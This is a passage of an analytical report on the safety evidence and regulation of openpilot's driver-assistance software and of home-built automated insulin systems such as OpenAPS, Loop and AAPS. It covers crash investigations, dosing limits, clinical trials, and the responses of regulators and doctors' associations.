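The panda cannot prevent this kind of failure. It is too early, though, to blame openpilot for all five crashes. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in several of them, but a device can be on while the driver or the car's own cruise control is in charge. On some models openpilot only steers, and the factory system handles speed and braking. The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA may close without finding a defect or extend into a further investigation that leads to a recall.

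The most direct question about comma.ai's safety argument is why driver monitoring did not prevent the Missouri crash, if the driver really was asleep. 汽车商业评论 pointed out that investigators still need to find out whether monitoring was active, what warnings it gave, and whether openpilot could slow that car at all. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026), NHTSA will examine the "safeguards that are intended to ensure safe operation" as well as the system's performance.

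A comparison with the average American death rate is too crude to show whether openpilot makes driving safer or more dangerous. comma.ai counts more than 400 million miles driven by its users. At the average rate, driving that far would cause about four deaths, and NHTSA has listed three. But comma.ai's total includes miles that people drove by hand, and NHTSA lists only the crashes it has connected with a comma device. openpilot users also probably drive newer cars than average, mostly on highways, where deaths per mile are lower.

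Even a crude crash rate can't be calculated for forks, because there seem to be no public figures for miles driven on each one, and banned devices don't upload their mileage. NHTSA has said that some of the five crashes may involve forks, but not how many. So the evidence can't show whether FrogPilot or any other fork crashes more often than the official version.

### The same crashes with a factory system

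Cars with factory-fitted systems hit stopped vehicles too. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, published *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles*. The report covers two night-time crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

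The NTSB faulted both the drivers and the system. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's own screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. Ford had also designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and trigger unnecessary braking. Difficulty with stopped vehicles is therefore not unique to openpilot or to open-source software.

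Ford's driver monitoring had weaknesses that matter for openpilot too. It gave a first warning after the driver looked away from the road for five seconds, but a brief glance back reset the timer. It also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. openpilot's monitoring may be better or worse, but its users have no comparable public test to judge it by.

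BlueCruise had these problems even though both Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had rated it favourably compared with its rivals. The NTSB noted that neither organisation evaluates adaptive cruise control, whereas the European testing programme Euro NCAP has since 2024 checked how it responds to stationary vehicles. This is another reason not to rely on openpilot's 2020 rating.

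Counting crashes would not give a fair comparison between Ford and comma.ai either. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. If a large carmaker with a data connection to its vehicles can miss fatal crashes for weeks, the federal crash data probably misses others, and the NTSB concluded the same.

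The NTSB also found that the federal government has no guidelines for designing Level 2 systems and no performance requirements for driver monitoring. On some points, comma.ai's fork rules are stricter than anything the government asks of carmakers. A developer who weakens driver monitoring breaks comma.ai's policy but no specific federal standard, so NHTSA would have to argue that the result is a defect.

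The Ford investigations had one clear advantage over the comma.ai case, because the NTSB knew whose software it was examining. Both cars were running the version of BlueCruise that Ford had installed at the factory. With a fork, investigators must first establish which code was running and who wrote the part that failed. FrogPilot's developers may be responsible if they introduced the fault, but a fault in a driving model they took unchanged from openpilot would have originated with comma.ai. Even then, a fix from comma.ai would reach FrogPilot's users only if the fork's developers adopted it or the users went back to the official version.

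## Home-built artificial pancreas systems: how they work and how safe they are

Researchers have tested home-built insulin systems in randomized trials and in studies of ordinary users, much more thoroughly than anyone seems to have tested openpilot. Without these systems, an openpilot user could simply drive the car, but a person with type 1 diabetes would still have to manage their glucose, and doing it by hand is risky too.

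### Why insulin is hard to dose

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. High glucose damages blood vessels and organs over years. A severe lack of insulin can also cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin can, within hours, lower glucose so far that the person becomes confused, has a seizure or loses consciousness. Doctors call an episode severe hypoglycaemia, or a severe low, if the person needs someone else's help to recover.

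Many patients wear a sensor that measures glucose under the skin every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin through a small tube. The pump delivers background insulin slowly at a scheduled rate, and the user adds a larger dose, called a bolus, for each meal. Even with both devices, the user faces dozens of potentially life-and-death decisions a day, according to *Transformations in Diabetes Care*.

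These decisions are difficult because insulin acts slowly. Even "fast-acting" insulin takes more than an hour to reach its full effect. Someone who looks only at the current reading may keep adding insulin while earlier doses are still working, and end up with low blood glucose a few hours later. An automated system therefore has to track the insulin already in the body as well as the glucose level.

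### Patients who did not wait

Patients first wanted access to their own data. Some reverse-engineered their sensors because they could not see the readings in real time on other devices, as *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* recounts. In 2013, patients and their families began working together online under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting. Katarina Braune, a Berlin paediatrician who has type 1 diabetes and uses an open-source system herself, told the Berlin Institute of Health that approval takes so long that new devices often lag several years behind what is technically possible.

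To close the loop, patients also needed a way to control the pump. *Open-source automated insulin delivery: international consensus statement* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration at a security conference in 2011, which showed that a Medtronic MiniMed pump would accept remote commands. This security weakness let patients connect their own software to a pump that regulators had approved for use without it.

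Dana Lewis, who has diabetes and describes herself as having "no medical or technology background whatsoever", helped create OpenAPS, which appeared in 2015 and ran on a small dedicated computer. The same year, Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed Loop for the iPhone, which has its own algorithm, and AndroidAPS, now usually called AAPS, brought the OpenAPS algorithm to Android phones. Patients were using all three before the FDA approved the first commercial system in 2016. Later iPhone apps, including FreeAPS X, iAPS and Trio, also use the OpenAPS algorithm.

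Commercial systems are now common in rich countries, but people still build their own. Some can't get or afford a commercial system, and others want to choose their own pump and sensor or adjust settings that manufacturers lock.

### Working out a dose

The design document from OpenAPS describes its original algorithm, oref0, in enough detail to follow by hand. It contains no machine learning, and most of the arithmetic is what patients and their pumps already use to calculate doses. Every five minutes or so, the software reads the sensor and the pump's recent history and predicts where glucose will end up:

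predicted glucose = current glucose − (sensitivity × active insulin)

Sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Active insulin is the insulin the body has received beyond the normal background supply but not yet used. If predicted glucose is too high or too low, the software changes the pump's background rate for the next 30 minutes.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL and her target is 100. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40, one unit is still active, and her scheduled rate is 1 unit per hour. The active unit should bring her down to 140, so she needs one more to reach 100. Delivering that unit over 30 minutes takes 2 units per hour on top of the scheduled 1, so the software calculates a rate of 3 units per hour.

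That rate may exceed OpenAPS's cap, which is the lowest of three values: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest rate in the patient's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for that moment. If her pump's maximum is 2.5 units per hour, she gets 0.75 extra units in the half hour instead of 1, and her predicted glucose is 110. The difference hardly matters, because the software will recalculate in five minutes.

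The cap matters more if the sensor is wrong. Suppose her glucose is still 180 but the sensor reports 300:

| | Correct reading | False reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor glucose (mg/dL) | 180 | 300 |
| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | 140 | 260 |
| Extra insulin needed to reach 100 | 1 unit | 4 units |
| Calculated rate for 30 minutes | 3 units per hour | 9 units per hour |
| Rate after the cap | 2.5 units per hour | 2.5 units per hour |
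| Extra insulin delivered in 30 minutes | 0.75 units | 0.75 units |

Without the cap, she would receive four extra units when she needed one. The calculation would put her glucose below zero, which in practice means a life-threatening low. With the cap she gets 0.75 units, slightly less than she needed, and the false reading does no harm if the next few are correct.

But the cap limits only the rate of insulin delivery, not the total. If the sensor keeps reading about 300, she gets another 0.75 extra units every half hour. After two hours she has had 3 extra units, enough to bring her true glucose down to about 20 if she eats nothing. The software counts the insulin it has given, but at a reading of 300 it will keep adding more until five units are active.

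OpenAPS set the cap low enough that a patient can always counteract a malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. That works if the patient is awake and notices. A sleeping patient depends on the low-glucose alarm, which won't sound because it uses the same sensor that is wrongly reporting 300.

A limit on total active insulin deals with this problem better. If the user sets it at 2 units, the software stops after one extra unit, whatever the sensor reading. OpenAPS sets its version of this limit to zero by default, so a new system does little except reduce insulin until the user raises it.

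Like the steering limits in openpilot's safety layer, these limits restrict the size of an action without checking whether the action is correct. An insulin dosing error leaves more time to react than a steering error, but insulin accumulates in the body and nobody can remove it.

### Later versions can give small boluses

The designers of oref0 did not let it give boluses, because if a bug made the software repeat one, the doses would add up, possibly to a lethal amount. Repeating a command to run the pump at a certain rate only keeps it running at that rate. If the connection fails during a temporary change of rate, the pump returns to its normal schedule within about half an hour.

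A later version, oref1, gives up part of this protection to respond faster to meals. It can give small doses called "super microboluses" every five minutes while setting the background rate to zero, so that it has some insulin to hold back if glucose starts falling. Before each dose, it checks the pump's history and reservoir level to make sure it has counted all the insulin already delivered.

In AAPS, a microbolus can be no larger than the smallest of three amounts: half the insulin currently needed, the scheduled background supply for a set period (30 minutes by default), and whatever remains under the limit on active insulin. For the patient above, the second amount is 0.5 units. If her sensor kept reading about 300, AAPS could give six doses of that size in half an hour, or 3 units, while the pump withheld 0.5 units of background insulin. She would get about 2.5 extra units, compared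 with 0.75 under the older method. This calculation leaves out AAPS's other checks, but it shows that the limit on active insulin matters much more once the software can give boluses.

If AAPS detects duplicate readings, a common sensor fault, it switches to a mode that can reduce insulin but normally can't add any. It also restricts microboluses for the FreeStyle Libre 1, an older sensor that might repeat old readings indefinitely after it fails. Wrong readings that vary and look plausible would be harder to detect.

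AAPS also caps the values that users can enter in the settings. For an adult using microboluses, the limit on active insulin can't be set above 22 units. That cap wouldn't protect the patient in the example, since 22 units would lower her glucose by 880 mg/dL, so she has to choose a sensible limit herself. She could also change the cap, because she builds the app from source code.

### Building the app and earning its features

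A user starts with a sensor and a pump that the software supports. Some pumps also need a RileyLink, a small device that translates between the phone's Bluetooth signal and the pump's radio frequency. When Braune and colleagues compared the systems, users needed a Mac or a virtual one, Apple's programming software and a developer licence to build Loop, and a computer with Android Studio, the standard tool for writing Android apps, to build AndroidAPS.

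AAPS has users build the app themselves because of medical device regulation. This also supports the idea that each user takes the risk. By November 2015, OpenAPS was telling people that using its tools released all contributors from liability. A court might not accept that release, especially if the injured person is a child whose parents built the system.

With the newer browser method, GitHub's servers build the app. AAPS's *Browser build* recommends that Android users go to a setup page that helps them create a private project on GitHub, start the build and download the finished app. For the user, this differs from downloading a ready-made app mostly in the accounts and menus involved, but the project relies on that difference to stay within the law.

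Being able to install programming tools is a poor test of whether someone can safely automate their insulin, because a person can do it well and still have the wrong sensitivity setting. The old method may still have kept out some careless people whom the new one lets in, since spending a weekend getting Android Studio to work took persistence.

AAPS tests users more directly. According to AAPS's *Completing the Objectives*, a new user must work through eleven stages, and the app unlocks features along the way. The third stage is a multiple-choice exam, in which a wrong answer locks the question for an hour. In the fourth, AAPS only suggests changes, and the user must carry out at least 20 of them by hand over at least seven days. In the sixth, AAPS can reduce insulin automatically but can't correct high glucose. The user must stay at this stage for five days, which gives them a chance to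 notice wrong settings before the software can use them to add insulin.

Full automatic control begins at the seventh stage and microboluses at the ninth, which lasts at least 28 days. The project expects the first eight stages to take about six weeks and the rest to take up to three months or longer. LoopKit also advises new Loop users to practise with manual control until they understand the app's predictions.

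The stages give users more training than many people get with a new medical device, though a user who knows some programming could remove the waiting periods from the code before building the app. Completing the stages also can't show whether the user still checks the settings a year later.

### What the randomized trials found

The best evidence comes from CREATE, a trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Dana Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial randomly assigned 44 people to a modified version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automatic insulin adjustment. Participants were aged 7 to 70.

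The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the AndroidAPS group it rose from 61.2% at the start to 71.2% in the last two weeks of the 24-week trial, while in the other group it fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three hours a day. Children and adults benefited about equally. Nobody in either group had a severe low or ketoacidosis. Two people left the AndroidAPS group because of connection problems.

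The trial then continued for another 24 weeks, with everyone using the open-source system. Over the whole period, time in range averaged 69.1% with automation and 56.9% without it. There were still no severe lows or ketoacidosis. Six people withdrew, all from the group that had just switched. Three withdrew because of hardware problems, two because they preferred their old treatment, and one because of skin irritation.

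These results are strong evidence that the algorithm improves glucose control compared with a pump and sensor alone, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents. In the first phase, 44 people used AndroidAPS for 24 weeks, or about 20 person-years in total. None of them had a severe low in that time, but the true rate could still be as high as 15 per 100 person-years. The extension brings the total to around 60 person-years and lowers that upper limit to about 5. A fault that seriously injured one user in a thousand each year would almost certainly not have shown up.

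The researchers also chose the software version, the pump and the sensor. The trial therefore provides less evidence about what happens when people choose their own parts and settings, or install a newly released version. The participants used a modified AndroidAPS 2.8, whereas AAPS's browser method requires version 3.3.2.1 or later.

A second randomized trial tested AndroidAPS in 20 adults for four weeks. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, judged its results similar to those of commercial systems, with no safety concerns. De Bock had also worked on CREATE. In 2026, *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* reported a trial in 49 surgical patients who had diabetes other than type 1. Those on an open-source system spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 61.2%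 on an ordinary pump, again without severe lows. But hospital staff can notice a failing sensor, so this trial provides little evidence about safety at home.

### New Loop users at home

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) is probably the most informative study of home use. It followed 558 Americans aged 1 to 71 who had just started using Loop with only the community's instructions. Their average time in range was 67% before they started and 73% over the next six months. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from paying closer attention to diabetes while learning a new system.

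Thirty-five participants had a total of 51 severe lows, a rate of 18.7 per 100 person-years. Five of these involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. Lum and colleagues attributed one of the 51 events to Loop itself. They acknowledged that the overall rate was higher than in studies of other automated systems, and suggested this might be because their weekly questions picked up more events, because nobody supervised the users, or because these users were at higher risk to begin with.

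The same participants had reported severe lows at a rate of 181 per 100 person-years for the three months before they enrolled. Loop may well have reduced severe lows, but probably by less than the 90% drop from 181 to 18.7, because the two rates are hard to compare. Participants reported the earlier events from memory, while the researchers reviewed each later event and required a description that fitted their definition. In addition, just 29 participants reported about two-thirds of the earlier events. Some may have started Loop because they had just had a terrible few months, and would have improved somewhat anyway.

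The missing participants are a bigger problem. Of the 799 people who enrolled, the researchers excluded 241, nearly all because they had supplied too little data or none. These could easily include people who quit after a frightening first week. Another 77 people, or 14% of those included, stopped sending Loop data before the six months ended. Fifteen said they had quit Loop, and nobody knows what happened to the other 62.

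The people who remained were not typical patients either. Among those who gave the information, 70% had a household income of at least $100,000, and 86% had a university degree or, for children, a parent with one. The participants' glucose control was also already good. Lum and colleagues found similar benefits among participants with lower incomes, but only 33 people in the study had a household income below $50,000. Tidepool, which employed at least one of the paper's authors, planned to use the data in its FDA application for a commercial version of Loop.

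### Compared with commercial systems

In 2022, Braune and colleagues knew of no randomized trial that directly compared home-built systems with commercial ones. Comparisons published since then seem to rely mostly on existing patient records.

An early comparison favoured the home-built systems. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* reports that British researchers compared 30 users of home-built systems with 38 users of Medtronic's 670G. After six months, time in range was 78.5% for the home-built group and 68.2% for the 670G group. But the 670G was the first commercial system on the market, and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups. *Retrospective Comparison of Commercially Available Automated Insulin Delivery* (Schütz, Rami-Merhar and colleagues, 2024) also used the 670G, because it was the only commercial system in Austria when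 the study started.

A more recent Canadian study found little difference between open-source and commercial systems. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, examined the records of 198 people aged 19 or younger in British Columbia, of whom 143 used Loop, iAPS or AndroidAPS and 55 used a commercial system from Tandem. At six months, time in range was 64.3% for the open-source group and 64.7% for the Tandem group. One person in each group had severe low blood sugar, and nobody had ketoacidosis.

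A diabetes clinic, BC Diabetes, built and supported the systems that patients used in this study, so a family that builds the app alone may not do as well. According to the 2018 German legal opinion, a clinician who helped patients in this way could have been prosecuted.

Hejla and colleagues call the open-source systems "non-inferior", a stronger claim than their data support. Researchers normally choose in advance how much worse a treatment may be and still count as non-inferior, but Hejla and colleagues mention no such margin in their methods. By 18 months, they had time-in-range figures for only 30 of the 143 open-source users and 33 of the 55 Tandem users. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 80 minutes a day worse to almost 90 minutes better.

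The study also included only people who had used their system for at least six months, so both groups leave out anyone who stopped earlier. It counted episodes of severe low blood sugar only while patients were still using the system.

Together, the comparisons suggest that a large average difference between home-built and current commercial systems is unlikely. They don't show which is safer, because each group had only one severe low, and one more in either group would have doubled that group's count.

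### Failures that nobody counts

People who build their own systems differ from other patients in ways that probably affect the results. In *Why #WeAreNotWaiting*, a survey of users' motives, one person said they loved tinkering and making things, and another had built a system for a hackathon and never stopped using it. Such users may notice a wrong setting that others would miss, but they may also take more risks with experimental features. These differences could make the software look better or worse than it would be for other patients, though better seems more likely.

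Data that users volunteer have a similar problem. Oliver and colleagues, two of whom worked for the device companies Roche and Dexcom, pointed out in 2019 that the data OpenAPS users donated covered only the periods when their systems were running. The data did not show how people had been doing before they started or why they stopped. Oliver and colleagues also had no doubt that people on home-built systems had had unreported severe lows, in addition to the one overdose the FDA had warned about.

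Even a complete count of accidents would not give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many people use these systems. A company that sold them would at least have sales records. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* gives a figure of around 1,500 users in 2019. Lum and colleagues estimated from RileyLink orders that up to 9,000 people were using Loop alone by February 2020. Braune and colleagues estimated more than 10,000 users of all systems in 2022, but by March 2024 only 3,262 people had reported using one, according to Hejla and colleagues.

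## How regulators responded to home-built insulin systems

On May 17, 2019, the FDA warned people with diabetes against using devices it had not reviewed, including home-built insulin systems, which patients had been using for about four years. The agency mentioned one report of an overdose.

### One overdose and two possible causes

The patient wore a glucose sensor that the FDA had authorized. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), a second device picked up the sensor's electronic signal, converted it to glucose values with an unauthorized algorithm, and sent them to an unauthorized automated dosing system. The dosing system repeatedly received falsely high values and gave insulin in response, until the patient had an overdose and needed medical treatment.

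The FDA could not tell which part had failed. The second device may have calculated the wrong values, or the dosing software may have misread the values it received. If the device was at fault, the software was working correctly with bad data, and a low limit on active insulin might have reduced the harm. If the software was at fault, anyone running the same version could have had the same accident. The FDA's press release named neither product, so other users could not tell from it whether they were using the same ones.

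This system differed somewhat from a typical home-built one. The parts of such systems generally have FDA approval, though not for use together, as the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) noted. Here the device that produced the glucose values had no approval, and the FDA said it was being marketed illegally.

### Whom the FDA addressed

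The FDA gave advice to patients and clinicians, telling patients to use only devices it had reviewed. It knew that some patients combined devices themselves because of cost or personal preference, and it suggested that they talk to their doctor and insurer about alternatives. It did not threaten patients, but it accused manufacturers of illegally marketing unauthorized devices, including glucose monitors that patients might build into dosing systems.

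Fierce Biotech's *FDA warns against DIY insulin systems, citing overdose report* interpreted the FDA's press release as a "not-so-subtle warning" to developers of the open-source software. That seems to read too much into the release, which was about manufacturers who market devices. It did not mention people who only publish code, and it announced no action against them. Developers may still have felt uneasy, since nobody had settled whether posting code with instructions counts as marketing a device.

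The FDA was much gentler than NHTSA had been with comma.ai, but NHTSA was dealing with a company about to sell a product. In the overdose case, the nearest equivalent to comma.ai was whoever sold the unauthorized glucose monitor, and the FDA could pursue that seller under ordinary device law, whatever the status of the dosing code.

The agency also promised to keep monitoring accidents and asked patients and clinicians to report them to its MedWatch programme. One report in about four years is weak evidence of how often accidents happened. People who have ignored the FDA's advice may also be reluctant to report accidents to it. Lum and colleagues, who surveyed new Loop users weekly, heard of many more episodes of severe low blood sugar, although they attributed only one to Loop itself.

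### French and British regulators on shared code

France's regulator, ANSM, went further in July 2020. After health professionals reported concerns, it told patients not to install home-built systems (*Diabète : prudence avec les applications permettant de créer soi-même un système*, 2020). It also warned that any person or company who makes such a program available without a CE mark, the European sign of conformity, risks administrative, financial or criminal penalties, as does anyone who provides help or advice on using one. Taken literally, this covers volunteers who answer questions about using these programs in online forums.

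ANSM argued that the programs are medical devices, because their purpose is to correct blood glucose, and so need a CE mark before anyone markets them. But it threatened people who only make them available, without explaining why giving code away should count as marketing. It named no developer, and it conceded that a home-built system that met the rules might suit some patients.

According to the British regulator's general guidance on medical software, the MHRA's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)* (2022), medical device rules cover open-source software, and a device can count as placed on the market even if the developer doesn't charge for it. The rules may also cover uncompiled source code if the developer supplies all the information needed to install it.

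AAPS has users build the app themselves to stay within the law, but on the MHRA's approach that may make no legal difference. The MHRA's guidance also covers people using an app that calculates a dose for them to inject. If they can't find a CE mark or its British equivalent, the UKCA mark, they should ask the developer and not use the app in the meantime. Anyone who followed this advice would have to stop using AAPS or Loop.

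It is still unclear whom the MHRA would hold responsible. In *#WeAreNotWaiting*, Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021) considered how British law would apply if a home-built system injured someone. They understood an earlier version of the guidance to include open-source code with full installation instructions, but could not say which of the many contributors would count as its producer. The producer might be whoever completes the final product, but that product could be either the published code with its instructions or the system the patient assembles from it.

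Dickson and colleagues also noted that the servers hosting the code are outside both the UK and the EU, and concluded that home-built systems fall through a gap "both legally and in practice". The practical gap is plausible, but the legal one is less certain because the MHRA seems to think its rules can apply to code like this.

British patients wanted a clearer answer. The Hippocratic Post quoted a policy manager at the charity Diabetes UK, who hoped the MHRA would use a consultation then under way to explain how it interpreted the law. The UK government's *Chapter 10 software as a medical device* records that several respondents wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "placing on the market" and "deployment", and that respondents also raised the management of open-source code.

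A web search found no statement on home-built systems from the German, Canadian or Australian regulators, which is only weak evidence that they made none. Open Forum's *Regulating medical devices in the ‘Internet of things’* reported that the software was not on Australia's register of medical devices. Most public guidance in these countries seems to have come from charities and professional associations. Oliver and colleagues compared statements from Diabetes UK, Diabetes Australia and the British branch of JDRF, a charity that funds research on type 1 diabetes. All three wanted users to have medical support, but none would endorse the systems.

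### What doctors could safely do

Advice to doctors on helping patients with the settings of home-built insulin systems varies widely by country.

In 2018, lawyers advising the German Diabetes Association said a doctor should tell a patient who uses a home-built insulin system that she is using medical devices improperly, explain the dangers, record this in writing, and keep a clear distance from the system. If the doctor trains her to use it, the doctor becomes the operator of a medical device and may be liable. If the doctor is careless and the patient is hurt or dies, the doctor could face criminal charges for negligence.

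The patients' organisation Diabetes Canada argued in a 2023 position statement that doctors who support patients using home-built insulin systems act within the law. A doctor who turns such a patient away without a referral to someone able and willing to help may be breaking the law. Austria's national diabetes association took a similar position in 2024. Its technology committee wrote in *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* that doctors may prescribe the approved parts, and that users should continue to receive help with their diabetes.

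Part of the disagreement may come from timing and authorship. The German lawyers wrote four years before the randomized CREATE trial reported its results, and Diabetes Canada wrote afterward. Three of the eight members of Diabetes Canada's panel had experience using home-built systems. Diabetes Canada's legal argument is convincing when applied to a doctor who abandons a patient, but less convincing for one who helps and gets a setting wrong, because a court could find that specific act careless.

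Dickson and colleagues took that risk more seriously. A British doctor who gives mistaken technical advice could be liable if the patient relies on it and comes to harm. They compared this to a doctor wrongly telling a couple that a vasectomy had worked. Doctors who don't know how the software behaves should therefore say so. Those who only provide information face little risk of liability, as long as they explain the material risks. A court may also reduce the damages if the patient's carelessness contributed to the injury.

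Doctors in Britain can also take a risk by refusing to prescribe. If a patient already has a pump and says she will connect it to dosing software, her doctor could be negligent if he stops prescribing her supplies and losing them harms her. But a doctor need not prescribe a pump that is not in the patient's clinical interests just because she wants to build a system.

In 2021, Dickson and colleagues thought it unlikely that a doctor would be negligent for never mentioning home-built systems, because medical journals still contained little evidence about them. The CREATE results, published the following year, weaken that reason.

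In practice, many doctors avoided the subject of home-built systems. In *Prescribing unapproved medical devices*, Roberts, Moore and Quigley (2021) wrote that even British specialists did not raise it, for fear of breaching guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. They argued that the guidance forbids neither discussing nor prescribing these systems. In a 2021 survey of 204 Canadian health professionals, cited by Diabetes Canada, 73% felt comfortable supporting patients on commercial systems and 22% felt comfortable supporting patients on home-built ones. Elezzabi (2025), in *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns*, described a community pharmacy that also had to consider its own liability when a patient on a home-built system needed uninterrupted care.

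### The 2021 consensus statement

In November 2021 Braune and colleagues tried to give clinicians common guidance on open-source insulin systems. The international group drew on 44 health professionals and four legal experts from more than 20 countries, and several professional organisations, including the International Diabetes Federation, reviewed the text. The group proposed weighing each patient's interests against the risks, rather than recommending open-source systems over commercial ones for everybody.

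According to *Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Children and Adolescents and Their Caregivers*, clinicians should learn about every treatment that could help people with diabetes, including open-source systems. They should support a patient who decides to use one, provided the patient understands the benefits and risks. For a child, parents and clinicians must also consider the child's welfare and seek the child's agreement.

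The statement made it easier for a doctor to agree to help a patient use one of these systems. British courts, for example, judge doctors partly by whether other responsible doctors would have done the same, and a doctor could point to the 44 professionals behind the statement as evidence. But the statement could not change the law, and a German doctor who followed it might still have ended up running what the 2018 lawyers considered a training course in the misuse of a medical device. All 44 professionals had also worked with these systems, so the group probably leaned towards people who viewed the systems favourably.

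Even supporters disagree about how much a clinic should help. Diabetes Canada wants patients to handle the hardware and code themselves, because someone who has not built the system may not know how to repair it, and there is no helpline. BC Diabetes, the clinic in the study by Hejla and colleagues, built the systems for its patients. This spares families the technical work but makes the clinic look much more like a manufacturer.

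### Parents who build for a child

An adult who builds a system has arguably accepted the risk, and Dickson and colleagues expected companies to raise this as one of their defences. The defence looks much weaker if a parent enters the wrong sensitivity setting and a four-year-old has a seizure at night, because the child never accepted the risk.

British law leaves most decisions about a young child's treatment to the parents. If they and the doctors cannot agree, a court decides what is in the child's best interests, considering the family's circumstances and views as well as the medical facts. Dickson and colleagues reported that no court had considered a home-built insulin system. They expected parents to need persuasive evidence that it would work at least as well as the approved alternative. The Canadian records might just meet that standard, because children did about equally well on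 open-source systems and on Tandem's commercial one.

How German law applies to parents is harder to work out. The lawyers distinguished between building a system for oneself and passing one to another patient. Parents fit neither description well, because they are not patients themselves but give the finished system to someone who is. It would be surprising if a prosecutor charged a parent for this, but Oliver and colleagues' summary of the legal opinion does not mention parents.

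Diabetes Canada gives a fictional but realistic example of why families risk using a home-built system. Ahmed is eight, and his school will treat low blood sugar in an emergency but will not help him with insulin at lunch. He qualifies for a publicly funded commercial system, but a parent would have to give up work to come in every day and help him use it. Instead, his parents build a system that lets them monitor his glucose and control his pump remotely, and they text the staff if something urgent comes up. The arrangement depends on the parents paying attention all day and on staff at a school that never agreed to supervise an unapproved device.

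### Pump makers and the open door

Pump makers had reasons to close their devices to outside software. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, and Dickson and colleagues noted that some makers knowingly left their pumps' communication protocols open. A court might regard that as a defect. The makers could answer that they never intended this use and had warned against it, and that the user did most of the work of building the system. The German lawyers thought that makers were not liable, because the patient had used the device contrary to its intended purpose. ANSM asked the companies to secure their products against hacking.

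Health Canada also raised a cybersecurity concern, warning that an unauthorized person might change the settings of certain older Medtronic pumps. The company had sold 2,620 of them in Canada. Health Canada advised patients to ask whether they should switch to a better-protected model. That is sensible for most owners, but a patient with a home-built system may be using the old pump because it accepts outside commands, which the newer model may not.

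MedTech Dive reported that JDRF had pledged, about two years before the FDA's warning, to help the industry move to open protocols. A pump maker could reasonably ask who would be liable for what the connected software did.

### Tidepool Loop and the FDA's three categories

The FDA's answer was to open the connections between devices but to review whatever connects. It created a category for each part of an automated system, with its own route to the market. Tidepool, the Californian nonprofit that took Loop's code through review, defines them as follows:

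- An integrated continuous glucose monitor (iCGM) is a sensor that meets the FDA's criteria for accuracy and safety in dosing insulin.
- An alternate controller-enabled (ACE) pump can work safely with more than one dosing algorithm.
- An interoperable automated glycemic controller (iAGC) is the algorithm, which can run in the pump, on a separate handheld device or in a phone app.

This spares a company from developing all three parts, which Braune and colleagues called challenging and expensive. It also addresses the weakness in the 2019 overdose, where an unreviewed device stood between the sensor and the dosing software. A controller that receives its values from an iCGM does not need such an intermediate device.

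Tidepool announced its project in 2018 and had applied to the FDA by the end of 2020, according to Stanford Health Care. JDRF and other charitable funders helped pay for the project. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop on January 23, 2023, as a prescription app for people aged six and over. According to ACP Diabetes Monthly's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing in type* (2023), the app adjusts background insulin automatically. It can also recommend a correction dose, which the user has to confirm.

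The cleared app had no compatible pump. Medtronic and Insulet had been development partners, but Medtronic stopped work on a compatible pump and Insulet chose to focus on its own automated system, Omnipod 5. MedTech Dive reported that the only interoperable pumps then on the market were cleared to work with their own manufacturers' controllers. Braune and colleagues had foreseen the problem in 2021, pointing out that the FDA's categories allow companies to cooperate but that no authority can require them to.

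Sequel's twiist, a pump system that uses Tidepool's algorithm, followed in 2024. *The Twiist with Tidepool Loop* (Ciprich, 2024) dates the announcement of its clearance to March 18, more than five years after Tidepool announced the project and about nine years after Loop first appeared. According to DiabetesWise, twiist can work with sensors that have the FDA's iCGM designation.

Clearance may be easier for the next project. Xtalks reported that a later applicant can use Tidepool Loop as the existing device with which it compares its own in a 510(k). AAPS or Trio could in principle follow the same route if an organisation were willing to become the manufacturer and pay for the work.

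### What the cleared version gained and gave up

| | Home-built Loop | Cleared version |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a fault | Unclear, though the developers put the risk on the user | A named company |
| Where complaints go | Volunteers in online groups | A company that must handle complaints and report serious injuries to the FDA |
| How a fix reaches users | Each user installs it | The company corrects or recalls the product, and the FDA checks the result |
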